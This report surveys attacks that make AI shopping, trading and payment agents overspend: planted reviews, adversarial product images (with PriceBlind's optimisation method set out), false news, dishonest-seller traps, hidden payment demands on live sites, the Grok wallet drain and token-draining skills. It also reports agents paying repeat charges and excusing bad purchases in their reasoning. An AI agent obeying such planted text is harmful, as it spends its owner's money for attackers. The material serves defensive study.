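| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1 | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% |

GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all date from late 2025, so the age of the model does not explain the difference between them. Their three rates match 14, 3 and 1 successes out of 19, so each may rest on very few cases, and it would be unwise to rank the models too precisely. But the gap between 5 and 74 percent is too wide to be chance, which suggests that an owner's choice of model matters a great deal for this attack.

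It is less certain that spreading the text over several pages caused these results. Jiang and colleagues compared gradual and single-message attacks only for a different goal, getting the agent to carry out an extra task such as sending an email. Making the attack gradual raised its success rate from 62.5 to 79.9 percent on GPT-4o and from 2.08 to 21.5 percent on GPT-5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both kinds completely. Some planted passages in the shopping attack were also direct orders to stop saving money, so some of the successes may have been ordinary prompt injections.

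The simulated attacker could watch how the agent reacted and rewrite its text. A real seller usually can't observe a customer's agent that closely, but could test text on the same commercial model and publish whatever worked.

### Altered product photographs

Many agents work from screenshots, so a merchant can also influence them through product images. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) developed an attack called PriceBlind that alters the photograph of an expensive product so that an agent told to buy the cheapest one picks it instead. The displayed price stays unchanged and legible. The attack changes each colour value in each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, so a person should not notice the alteration.

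#### How the alteration works

The attacker does not choose the changes by hand. A program starts with faint random noise over the photograph and adjusts it 50 times, each time in the direction that reduces a number called the loss. The loss measures how far the picture still is from having the desired effect. To calculate it, the attacker needs full access to at least one model. For the attack on closed commercial models, Qian and Kang used two open ones, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6, as stand-ins. The loss has two terms:

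*L* = *L*(action) + 1.5 × *L*(decoupling)

The action term falls as the stand-in models become more likely to click the expensive product. The program gives each model the screenshot and the instruction to buy the cheapest item, then computes the probability that the model answers with the screen position of the expensive one. The term is a weighted sum of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. For one model with a weight of 1, raising the probability from 1 percent to 50 percent lowers the term from 4.6 to 0.7.

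The decoupling term rewards a picture that the model associates with cheap goods. An image encoder, the part of the model that processes pictures, converts each picture into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures the similarity. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Qian and Kang took 500 photographs of goods that cost less than $20, such as pens, plastic containers and cleaning supplies, and averaged their embeddings. The term for one encoder is:

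1 − cos(altered photograph, cheap average) + 0.5 × cos(altered photograph, original photograph)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the untouched photograph has a similarity of 0.3 to the cheap average. Its similarity to itself is 1, so the term starts at 1 − 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2. If the alterations raise the photograph's similarity to the cheap average to 0.7 and lower its similarity to the original to 0.4, the term falls to 1 − 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The photograph still looks the same to a person, but the encoder now places it nearer to inexpensive goods.

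The attack succeeded in 82 percent of cases with both terms, compared with 45 percent with the action term alone and 39 percent with the decoupling term alone. When the decoupling term has little weight, the agent more often reads the price and rejects the product.

#### How often it succeeded

Qian and Kang built 200 test scenes in the style of Amazon, eBay and Taobao. Each scene had one cheap item ($10 to $50) and one expensive item ($200 to $2,000). The attack succeeded if the agent selected the expensive one.

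| Agent or model | Access to the model | Clean photograph | Altered photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v2 (Qwen-VL) | Full | 4% | 82% |
| AppAgent (LLaVA-1.6) | Full | 4% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | None | 2% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | None | 2% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 2% | 35% |

The last three rows show transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepared the photograph on the open models and then used it against a closed one. Success depended heavily on using both open models, since photographs prepared on Qwen-VL alone fooled the closed models only 9 to 13 percent of the time. Random noise of the same strength raised the rate on Mobile-Agent-v2 only to 7 percent, so the particular pattern matters, not just the damage to the picture.

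A supplementary test comes closest to measuring overspend. When agents were told to buy an item strictly under $50, the attack still succeeded about 68 percent of the time. Every expensive item in the benchmark cost at least $200, so each of those choices cost at least four times the limit. The attack succeeded more often when the request was vaguer, at about 91 percent for a "budget-friendly" option and 95 percent for the best deal as soon as possible. Qian and Kang warn against comparing these figures directly with the main results. The agents also only chose a product and did not pay for it. If they had tried to pay, a hard limit of $50 would have blocked the purchase.

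Qian and Kang also examined how the altered photograph affects attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. In Qwen-VL, the average weight on the price text fell from 0.28 to 0.11, while the weight on the visual input rose from 0.32 to 0.58.

In 45 percent of the successful attacks that the researchers inspected, the agent's written reasoning acknowledged the high price but described the product as basic or good value. In 30 percent it ignored the price, and in 25 percent it attributed a neighbouring product's price to the expensive one. A model's explanation need not match what caused its choice, so this is only weak evidence of why the attacks worked. But it suggests that an owner who reads the agent's reasoning may find a plausible excuse for a bad purchase.

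#### What the attacker has to know

These results depend on strong assumptions. The program needs the screenshot, or at least a stable page layout, because it alters the photograph to make the agent click at a particular position. A real merchant seldom knows which products will appear next to its own, or where on the screen. Qian and Kang acknowledge that someone who simply uploads a picture would not have this much information.

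The attack also depends on the agent relying on screenshots. Its success rate fell from 82 to 52 percent when the agent received the page's underlying text as well as the screenshot, and to 13 percent when it received only the text. Most models in the study use an image encoder from the CLIP family, which learns to match pictures with captions. In a preliminary test on two encoders from outside that family, the attack succeeded 39 and 45 percent of the time. A separate price check before the agent acts reduced the attack's success rate on Mobile-Agent-v2 to 12 percent.

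The closed models had an easier task than a real shopping agent would. Each received one screenshot and returned one position to click. They could not open the product page, recheck the price or reverse the choice at the checkout. Those extra steps might prevent some bad purchases, but they would also give a seller more chances to influence the agent.

#### Newer models

Qian and Kang published the study in July 2026, but the closed models they tested date from mid-2024. Companies have since released several generations of models, and the 35 to 41 percent transfer rates may not apply to them.

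Two other experiments used newer models, although neither had a price limit. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) describes an image attack on computer-use agents, which operate a screen much as a person would. The targets included Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V, both much newer than the open models in the PriceBlind study. The test shop displayed five fashion products at a time, and the researchers prepared 40 adversarial product images. They left out all prices because a model might otherwise always choose the cheapest item. The experiment therefore tests whether an image can redirect a choice between equally acceptable products, but not whether it would still work against a visible price difference, which is what matters for a budget.

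StakeBench tested a cruder attack on BrowserUse with GPT-5. The agent had to choose the best of three packs of Diet Pepsi, and the picture of the 15-pack carried false bestseller badges. The model could read the badges as a person could, so the attack needed no hidden pixel pattern. Over 30 runs per condition, the badges raised the rate at which the agent chose the 15-pack from 10 percent to 76.67 percent. When the 15-pack also had a low customer rating, the agent chose it 23.33 percent of the time, so the rating countered most of the effect but perhaps not all.

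This small test covered one brand and did not measure what the agent spent. A larger pack usually costs more, but it can be cheaper per can. Still, the test shows that a false badge in a picture can mislead a fairly recent model. A merchant can make such a badge without access to any model or knowledge of the page layout.

### False news and trading agents

Agents that trade shares can be steered in a similar way, through the news and social media posts they use to decide whether to buy, sell or hold. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how easily false posts could change these decisions. Their attacker could publish text that the agent's news feed would pick up, but had no access to the agent, its prompt or its model.

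The main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and made decisions about 15 American stocks. False information changed its decision in 62 percent of runs. Planted instructions, such as an order to ignore its trading policy, did so in only 14 percent. Two short false reports, one that a company's chief executive had been arrested and one that a finance chief had admitted to inflating revenue, changed the decision on every stock in every repetition.

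The difference resembles the StakeBench results. An instruction to ignore the trading policy conflicts with the agent's task, whereas a report of an arrest is information the agent is supposed to act on. The agent cannot tell that the report is false unless something outside the text verifies it. Removing a named source or a "breaking" label from such a false report, without changing the claim, could reduce the success rate from 100 percent to zero.

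Using a larger model helped against some kinds of false content but not others. Invented panels of technical indicators had often worked on the smaller model but did not affect GPT-4o. False reports of specific events still changed GPT-4o's decisions 93 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did no better.

On GPT-4o-mini, the invented indicators were much better at causing a trade than at preventing one that the agent's real data supported. They changed the decision in 91 percent of runs when the agent had been about to hold, and in 12 percent when it had been about to buy.

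Wang and Saxena count an attack as successful if the false text changes the agent's action or the number of shares, so these percentages are not rates of overspending. The agent does not have to exceed a limit, and it may spend less. In one set of tests, 60 of the 543 successful attacks were bad news that made the agent cancel a planned purchase.

Each agent had $20,000 of buying power, and an injection led it to commit about $16,000 in the direction the attacker wanted. That is about 80 percent of the budget, so a spending cap of $20,000 would not have prevented it.

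## Overcharging sellers and hidden payment demands

A seller can overcharge an owner even when the agent picks the right product. Suppose the shoe-buying agent, with its hard limit of $100, decides to buy a suitable pair listed at $40. The seller can still collect more than $40.

- The seller can charge twice. The agent pays $40, and the seller claims that the payment failed, or just asks for it again. If the agent pays, the total is $80.
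- The seller can quote more than the listed price. The listing shows $40 and the checkout quote is $55. To notice, the agent has to compare two numbers that may be far apart in its prompt.
- The seller can invent a fee. The false "clearance fee" of $35 brings the total to $75.
- The seller can raise a recurring price slowly. This doesn't work on a single pair of shoes, but it can work on data or computing services that an agent buys thousands of times.

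The totals for the shoes are all under $100, so the hard limit doesn't block them. Checking which product the agent chose would not reveal a problem either.

Honest merchants also ask for second or higher payments, because card payments sometimes fail, checkouts add shipping, and prices go up. An agent that refused any second charge would block legitimate purchases, such as a second pair of shoes.

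### A small price that rises slowly

An agent that follows a market might request data 50 times an hour, or 1,200 times a day. The data would cost $6 a day at $0.005 per request and $48 a day at $0.04. Prices of this size are realistic, since agents in the tests by Chen and colleagues paid $0.002 for the contents of a web page, $0.0075 for market listings and $0.010 for a web search.

A seller who multiplied the price by eight overnight might attract attention, but could reach the same price in three weeks by raising it about 10.4 percent a day, which doubles it every week.

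| Time since the start | Price per request | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $0.005 | $6 |
| One week | $0.01 | $12 |
| Two weeks | $0.02 | $24 |
| Three weeks | $0.04 | $48 |

Each payment is at most four cents, and the price rises by at most 0.4 cents a day. Over the first three weeks, the owner pays about $404 instead of $126, and after that loses $42 a day.

A cap of $0.05 per payment would never block any of these requests. A cap of $30 a day would start to block them on the eighteenth day, but a seller who knew or guessed that cap could stop raising the price at $0.025. The agent would then spend $30 a day and the owner would lose $24 of it, or $720 over 30 days. Comparing each price with the original price would help, but comparing it with the previous day's doesn't help much if the owner tolerates rises of, say, 15 percent.

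Payment over x402 makes this easy, because the seller's server can send a new quote with every request. The method works only if the agent stays with one seller. It is also hard to say when it becomes an attack, because a seller who openly lists each new price deceives nobody. The money is wasted only if the agent could have bought the same data for less elsewhere, or if the data are no longer worth the price to the agent's owner.

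This example is arithmetic and not a documented case. There is much better evidence on repeat charges and inflated quotes.

### How 12 models dealt with dishonest sellers

Agent Money Benchmark, by Chen and colleagues, includes 80 payment tasks. In each task, a client asks for a calculation, sets a budget for buying data, and requires an expense report. The agent looks through offers from several simulated sellers, pays for data in USDC, and works out the answer. Before paying, it can compare the quote with the listed price, check whether the quote has expired, and review its earlier purchases. A program with fixed rules then checks the payments on the blockchain against the quotes, the deliveries, the expense report, and the correct answer.

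The researchers ran 12 configurations (models with particular settings) once on every task, for a total of 960 runs. They sorted the tasks by main difficulty, although one task can involve several difficulties.

| Main difficulty | Tasks | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation and accounting | 27 | 276 of 324 (85.2%) |
| Buying data within a budget | 27 | 304 of 324 (93.8%) |
| Dishonest sellers | 26 | 205 of 312 (65.7%) |

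The agents were much better at working within a budget than at handling dishonest sellers. Tasks with dishonest sellers made up about a third of the runs but 61 percent of the failures.

#### Repeat charges and inflated quotes

When a seller asked an agent to pay again for data it had already bought, the agent paid in 52 of 108 encounters (48 percent). When a seller quoted more than its listed price, the agent paid in 60 of 343 encounters (17 percent). These two tricks account for 112 of the 141 times that a seller's trap worked. The other 29 include cases where an agent accepted the wrong delivery.

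An agent can easily detect both tricks from its own receipts and the seller's price list, which it already has. The failures occur because the model has to start that check itself, just as it has to keep its own running total when its spending cap is only in the prompt.

Agents agreed to repeat payments 48 percent of the time on average, but hardly any models were close to that rate. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests for a repeat payment, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, paid all nine it received. Only seven of the 12 configurations ever paid twice for the same data. If each configuration received about nine such requests, those seven paid roughly 80 percent of the time. An owner's risk from repeat charges therefore depends mostly on which model the agent uses.

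The two rates have different kinds of denominator, because the agent's own behaviour affects which traps it meets. An inflated quote counts as soon as the seller sends it, even if the agent was only comparing offers, whereas a repeat charge can come only after the agent has paid that seller once. This difference may explain part of the gap between 17 and 48 percent, since an agent that is still comparing offers can easily choose another seller.

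#### Keeping to a budget and resisting a seller

The table shows each model's results. The last column is the number of tasks on which the model made at least one payment or budget error.

| Model | Budget tasks passed (of 27) | Dishonest-seller tasks passed (of 26) | Tasks with a payment or budget error (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 | 26 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27 | 25 | 0 |
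| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27 | 20 | 4 |
| Beam 1.0 | 23 | 16 | 10 |
| GLM 5.3 | 24 | 12 | 19 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25 | 12 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23 | 9 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20 | 2 | 26 |

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 both passed every budget task, so testing them on budgets alone would have shown no difference between them. But of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, Opus passed 25 and Sonnet only 7. Beam 1.0 did worse than Sonnet on budgets but much better against dishonest sellers.

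The widest gap is between GPT-6 Astra, which passed all 26 of those tasks, and GPT-6 Luna, which passed two. Luna's 24 failures can't all be attributed to scams, because a model that gets the sums wrong fails the task whether or not the seller cheats. Luna also failed 13 of the 27 calculation tasks, and 18 of its 44 failures across the benchmark involved no payment or budget error. Astra fell for none of the 127 traps it met. Sellers' traps worked on Luna in 28.1 percent of encounters, slightly less often than on DeepSeek V4 Pro (31.4 percent), though DeepSeek passed more of the tasks.

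Sonnet scored 7 out of 26 against dishonest sellers, but at least seven of its 19 failures involved no payment or budget error. Its nine repeat payments are therefore firmer evidence of payment errors than its overall score.

#### Whether anything enforced the budget

Chen and colleagues most likely gave the budget as an instruction and checked afterwards whether the models had kept to it. They state that the task budget "caps" the data charges, but they describe no component that would block a payment. The budget appears in the client's instructions, as in "Data-purchase budget: $0.024", and the grading includes budget errors. If software had refused every payment above the budget, the 304 passes out of 324 would be little evidence of the models' restraint.

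The researchers gave each of the 175 failed runs one primary label, and exceeding the budget isn't among the main ones. Duplicate payments account for 55 runs and prices above the listed price for another 55. The rest have labels such as a wrong answer, an expired quote or an incorrect expense report. It is therefore unclear whether the models almost never exceeded a budget or something prevented them from doing so. The case in which a seller tried to charge twice for a company filing doesn't settle the question, because both agents still had half of their budget left.

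#### Waste that is not theft

The benchmark's headline figure is an estimate of waste per $100 of spending, from $21.00 for Claude Fable 5.2 to $70.80 for GPT-6 Luna. It is easy to mistake this for the amount that dishonest sellers took. The estimate assigns half of the $100 to the payment tasks and half to a second part of the benchmark, 76 research questions that agents answered with data from live sources:

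waste = 50 × (wasted share of payment costs) + 50 × (wasted share of research costs)

Fable 5.2 wasted 2.7 percent of what it spent on the payment tasks and 39.2 percent of what it spent on the research questions. With $50 spent on each, that comes to about $21 wasted. About $19.60 of this went on research answers that missed some of the available points, and most of the cost of those answers came from running the model.

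On the payment tasks, all the money spent on a failed run counts as wasted, including the cost of the model. A duplicate charge of $0.001 can therefore count as a loss of about $0.44, the average cost of a payment task with Sonnet 5.5. This may be a fair way to value a job the owner can't use, but it doesn't measure what a cheating seller gains.

The research questions show how much an agent can waste when nobody sets a trap. On one question, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each spent the full $0.030 budget on three web searches. Sol's answer scored 100 out of 100, and Luna's scored zero. On another, DeepSeek V4 Pro spent $0.060 on eight purchases and ran out of turns before submitting anything.

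#### How far the results carry over

The benchmark's budgets were only a few cents, so it can't show whether a model that pays a tenth of a cent twice would be more careful with $100. In the case of the company filing, paying twice was also the cheaper option.

The sellers were simulated too, and they all received payments in the same wallet, so a payment address couldn't help tell them apart as it might in a real market. Simulated sellers also earn nothing from a successful trick, so they have less reason than a real fraudster to keep improving it.

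Each task was run only once, so the differences between the top models mean little. A model that scored 26 out of 26 could have a true pass rate as low as 87 percent. The gap between Opus and Sonnet on repeat charges is far too large to be due to chance, though each model had only nine encounters.

The researchers work for BlockRun, which has a commercial interest in agents that pay. According to a partner page from Circle, the company behind USDC, BlockRun's products include a directory of more than 700 services that accept x402 and a gateway through which customers pay for language models from a wallet. The published results do not make that business look especially good, since nine of the 12 configurations fell for at least one trap, but no one independent appears to have repeated the test.

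### Payment demands on live websites

Security researchers have found invented fees on public websites, in text aimed at AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, describes a site that poses as documentation for a Python library. Its operators filled the page with search terms so that a developer or an agent trying to fix an installation error would be likely to find it.

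Text outside the visible area of the page presents a $3 developer licence as the fix for the error. The operators repeated the claim in the page's structured data, a machine-readable description meant for search engines. Zscaler suspects that some agents give such data more weight than ordinary text. An agent can pay by card through Stripe, a legitimate payment company, or send about $3 in the cryptocurrency ether to a fixed address. After an ether payment, a script on the page generates a worthless key.

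The site shows the same fee openly to human visitors, so this is an ordinary scam that its operators extended to agents. Buying a licence looks like a step towards finishing the agent's task, so the attack doesn't need to divert the agent from it. Planted reviews worked on shopping agents, and false news worked on trading agents, for much the same reason.

Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten software repositories, each linking to a similar website. According to SC Media, these sites ask for small payments for things such as settling a copyright dispute or downloading a market analysis.

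#### Why the sums are small

Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the low amounts, between $1 and $5, may be deliberate. Sums this small are unlikely to trigger a fraud alert or make an owner suspicious, and they fit within agents' typical spending limits. Nobody has reported evidence of the operators' intent.

The explanation makes sense only if something would stop a larger payment. One payment of $5,000 brings in about as much as 1,667 payments of $3, so if agents have no spending limit, a $5,000 demand could fail almost every time and still earn more than a $3 demand. If agents have a hard limit of $20, the $5,000 demand earns nothing and the $3 demand is unaffected. Hard limits may therefore push attackers towards small fees, which is good for each owner but does not stop the fraud.

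Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes a website, found by the security company Forcepoint, with an instruction to AI agents in a part of the page's code that browsers don't display. The instruction is to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and it includes the steps to complete the payment. Another site in the collection uses made-up metadata to steer agents to a Stripe donation page. Sewani reports no completed payment in either case.

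Sewani argues that the $5,000 instruction is a working attack rather than a probe because it specifies the exact amount, address and steps. That seems too strong. An exact amount takes no more effort to write than a vague one, and most spending limits would block a demand this large, which would also stand out on any account statement. The detail shows what the writer wanted to happen, but not that the writer had tested the instruction or had good reason to expect payment.

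#### How common the demands are

Counting these discoveries is harder than it looks, because different firms report the same sites. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, which the research group of Palo Alto Networks published in March 2026, already includes the website with the $5,000 instruction. It also includes three other payment demands:

- a page whose hidden text pushes the agent to buy "prototype" running shoes for $45;
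- a script that tries to get the agent to sign its user up for a paid subscription;
- a page that directs the agent to a payment link for a donation.

Zscaler also lists the shoe site among those connected with the fake licence. Adding up the three firms' findings would count both that site and the $5,000 page twice.

Payment demands are a small share of the instructions people plant for AI systems. In Unit 42's data, the most common aim was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6 percent), followed by destroying data (14.2 percent) and getting past automated content moderation (9.5 percent). Unauthorised payments ranked below these three, so they accounted for at most 9.5 percent.

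Google looked for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that adds snapshots of two to three billion web pages every month. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, had a Gemini model classify the matches, and checked the results by hand. They found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results, and efforts to keep AI systems away from a site. Google does not describe payment demands as one of the main categories. The malicious examples aimed to steal or delete data. They were few and crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners.

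Google also reports that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could represent very few pages. The search could also undercount malicious pages, because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and a search for well-known phrases can miss a demand that reads like a normal licence fee.

### Whether agents pay these demands

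Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and tested it on the fake documentation site with 26 language models. Four of the models made the payment: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's older Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3. The test ran in an isolated environment and used no real money.

The researchers gave the agent no spending limit because they wanted to measure the most damage the site could do. But the fee was only $3, so almost any limit would have allowed it. The agent's instructions probably mattered more. They told it to help developers with coding problems and to decide for itself which tools to use and when, but did not mention spending. In the shopping tests with planted reviews, removing the user's explicit permission to buy lowered the attack's success rate, so a narrower prompt might have helped here too.

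Four out of 26 is a count of models, not an attack success rate, because Zscaler does not state how many times it ran each one. A model that pays in one run out of ten could appear in either group. The four also have newer successors. However, Gemini 3 Flash mostly resisted the gradual persuasion in AgentLAB, so a model that resists one way of wasting money may not resist another.

In a second test, Zscaler used a fake site that imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contains hidden text that labels it as the official address. The researchers removed the payment tools and asked each model which sites were trustworthy. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web pages without the real address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page available. No model accepted it when the real DeBank site was also present. An agent that trusts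 the wrong site may go on to pay the wrong party.

#### No matching payment

The ether address on the fake documentation site has received money, but in larger amounts than the site asks for. Zscaler suggests that the attacker may have used the address in earlier schemes. SC Media adds that no payment of the requested size had arrived, which is fairly good evidence that no agent had paid by that route when the researchers looked. Payments through the Stripe link can't be checked this way, because card payments don't appear on a blockchain.

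Zscaler's report on the two campaigns documents malicious sites and sandbox tests but no victim who lost money. However, the OECD's public database of AI incidents has an entry on the case, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026). According to the entry's AI-generated summary, the campaigns resulted in financial losses.

### Losses by agents in real use

At least one deployed agent has lost a large sum. In May 2026 an attacker emptied a cryptocurrency wallet that belonged to the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The wallet came from Bankr, a service that automatically creates wallets for X accounts and carries out transactions through an agent called Bankrbot.

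BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes how the attacker first gave the wallet a digital token that unlocked its ability to transfer funds, then used a coded message to get the transfer authorised. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that the message was in Morse code and that the wallet sent 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB. The attacker did not need the wallet's private key, the secret code that normally controls it.

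Estimates of the value range from about $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, said about 80 percent had been returned. AMBCrypto reports estimates of 80 to 88 percent and cautions that official statements had not fully confirmed the details. On those figures, between $18,000 and $40,000 remained outstanding. The attacker may keep some of it as an informal reward for finding the flaw, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*.

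This was a real loss through planted text, but it does not resemble the seller's tricks in Agent Money Benchmark, because nobody sold anything and the agents did not overpay for something their owner wanted. It isn't clear who the owner was. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's X account alone controlled it, so there was apparently no person who could set a budget. CryptoSlate notes that the recovery depended on people coordinating after the transfer, not on limits before it. A hard limit of $1,000 per transfer would have forced the attacker to make at least 150 transfers instead of one.

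Other thefts from cryptocurrency agents may not belong in this category. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, an article on the developer site dev.to, argues that the attacker who stole from the agent AIXBT had gained access to the dashboard its operators used to control it, although many people had blamed prompt injection. Someone with that access can order a payment however well the model resists deception. The article also includes Freysa, a public game from November 2024 in which players were supposed to attack the agent. Lists of "AI agent losses" that mix such cases with attacks using planted web text are a poor guide to how often planted text works.

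One reason for the lack of documented overcharging may be that agents don't yet spend much money with unfamiliar sellers. *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, a funding proposal on the website Manifund, reports that the whole x402 registry had 15,155 listings on 21 August 2026, with a combined volume of about $32,000 in 30 days. One gift card service accounted for 68 percent of that, leaving roughly $10,000 for all the others. The median listing took in two cents a month. A fraudster would earn almost nothing in a market this small, though the figures are one person's count and don't include sellers outside the registry.

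The other reason is that small losses are hard to notice. The Grok theft became news because a six-figure sum left a public wallet in one transfer. When an agent pays $3 for a worthless licence key, or four cents for data that used to cost half a cent, the charge looks like any other business expense. Its owner has to recognise the charge as wrong before anyone can report it.

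## Attacks that raise the cost of running the agent

The owner of the shoe-buying agent also pays for the model's tokens and for some tool calls, so an agent that compares shoes for an hour and buys nothing still costs the owner money. The provider charges separately for the tokens in each prompt (input) and the tokens the model writes (output).

A cap on purchases doesn't limit model charges, because the payment gate checks only payment requests and the provider adds the cost of model calls directly to the owner's account. With a hard limit of $100 on purchases, the agent could buy a $60 pair of shoes and still run up $200 in model charges while doing so. Limiting the size of each model request doesn't cap the total either. Microsoft's *TokenOps* argues that a component that checks one request at a time misses the total for a whole run, in which the agent retries steps, builds up a longer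 prompt and passes work to other agents. The bill also arrives too late to prevent overspending, so a defence has to act during the run.

In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker deliberately raises the cost of running an agent. They can make the agent take more steps, write more at each step, or process more old text at each step.

### Sources that keep adding work

A research agent usually has instructions to follow up related material, so an attacker can create work for it without planting a command. Suppose every page on a fake site links to five new pages. Starting from one page, an agent that follows every link will have opened 156 pages after three rounds of links and 781 after four.

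Forcepoint, the company that found the web page demanding $5,000, simulated this kind of attack. According to SC Media, its researchers gave an AI research assistant a poisoned source that answered every lookup with an inflated list of related topics. Without a call budget or a depth limit, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With both limits and a circuit breaker, which stops a run when its tasks multiply too fast, it made one call at a simulated cost of $0.02.

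The simulation shows how the attack works but measures very little. The $10 total is 500 calls at $0.02 each, and the demonstrators chose both the call limit and the price. They also simulated the tool lookup, and Forcepoint has not yet seen a real case. An agent that stops after one call has probably not done much research, so $0.02 isn't the price of a finished job.

The scenario comes from the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, a community-written list of the main security risks in applications built on language models. It falls under unbounded consumption, which ranks sixth, up from tenth in 2025. OWASP drew on thousands of real incidents for the new edition, but the category also covers copying a model by sending it huge numbers of queries, so the higher rank is weak evidence about how often people attack an agent's budget.

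### Tools that demand repairs

A malicious tool can also reject the agent's work and tell it to try again. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that users extend with skills, which are written instructions, often with a small program attached. The researchers replaced a harmless skill for looking up BBC headlines with a malicious one that required a fake verification procedure.

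At each stage, the agent had to write out a long sequence of numbers in full. The skill's program then returned an instruction to continue or, if the sequence contained a mistake, to fix it and repeat the stage. After the last stage, the program returned the correct headline, so the user got what they had asked for.

The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with real billing. The researchers tried three versions of the attack.

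| Skill | Tokens in the session | Compared with the harmless skill | Headline delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 28,000 | 1× | Yes |
| 2 stages of 50 numbers | 125,000 | 4.5× | Yes |
| 3 stages of 1,000 numbers | 190,000 | 6.8× | Yes |
| 5 stages of 2,000 numbers | 249,000 | 8.9× | No |

(The paper gives the increase for the mildest version as about 6 times, but its token counts work out to 4.5.)

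The attack that failed used the most tokens, so a study that counted only completed attacks would leave out the most expensive run. After several rejections, the agent decided that the verification system was faulty and looked for another way to get the headline. It tried the standard skill, searched the web, shut down stuck processes and went back to the original service. This took more than 11 minutes, compared with less than two for the 1,000-number version.

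In the 1,000-number version, the agent made mistakes in its first two attempts, then wrote a one-line program to generate the sequence. This reduced the output for each stage from about 1,000 tokens to about 30. Dong and colleagues think this shortcut is the main reason their increases are far below the 65 to 658 times reported in an earlier simulator experiment. The agent in the simulator could call only the malicious tool, so it couldn't write a program.

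These results seem to come from one run of each version, and the researchers did not measure the cost in dollars. The total token count may understate the increase in cost, because output rose from about 425 tokens to about 14,000 in both successful attacks, and providers usually charge more per output token than per input token.

Whether the owner notices an attack depends partly on how they use the agent. OpenClaw shows every tool call in a chat app, only short progress messages in its terminal, and nothing when it runs a scheduled task. Dong and colleagues mention user reports of 5.7 million tokens used overnight by automations that were misconfigured rather than attacked.

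*SkillBloat* (2026) describes a similar attack on coding agents, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a skill to make it more expensive. Across four combinations of agent and model, token use rose on average by 5.4 to 10.2 times, and by 75.9 times in the most extreme case. The cost of one very simple task on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from $0.21 to $5.41. The averages use the best attack found for each task, so a typical malicious skill would probably increase token use by less.

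### Outputs that the owner pays for again and again

A language model does not retain the conversation between calls, so the agent's software usually resends all of it at every turn. If a tool returns *m* tokens and the software keeps them in the prompt for *n* further turns, they add about *m* × *n* input tokens to the bill.

Zhang and colleagues use a list price of $0.15 per million input tokens for Mistral Small 4. At that price, a tool output of 5,000 tokens that stays in the prompt for 20 turns adds 100,000 input tokens, which cost 1.5 cents.

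Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less for that text when the next prompt starts with it. The cached price for Mistral Small 4 is $0.015 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price. The owner pays the full price for the output once and the cached price 19 times, for a total of about 0.2 cents.

The cost grows much faster if a malicious tool returns another padded output at every turn. The second call to the model then includes one output, the third includes two, and so on. If the starting prompt has *P* tokens, each output has *T* tokens and the agent calls the model *N* times, the total input is:

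*N* × *P* + *T* × *N*(*N* − 1) / 2

The table gives the cost of the outputs alone, at the same prices.

| Tool outputs of 5,000 tokens | Added input tokens | Without caching | With full caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, kept for 20 turns | 100,000 | $0.015 | $0.002 |
| 20, one per turn | 1,050,000 | $0.158 | $0.029 |
| 40, one per turn | 4,100,000 | $0.615 | $0.089 |

Doubling the number of outputs from 20 to 40 almost quadruples the cost without caching and triples it with caching. At $3 per million input tokens, the 40 outputs would cost $12.30 without caching.

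Owners can't count on the full caching discount. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, caching halved the cost of sessions on Mistral but saved only 0.9 percent on Groq, where 2 percent of the input tokens came from the cache.

In an OWASP example, the cost per turn climbs from $0.001 to about $0.50 by turn 100. If the cost rises steadily, the session costs about $25, although no single request costs more than about $0.50.

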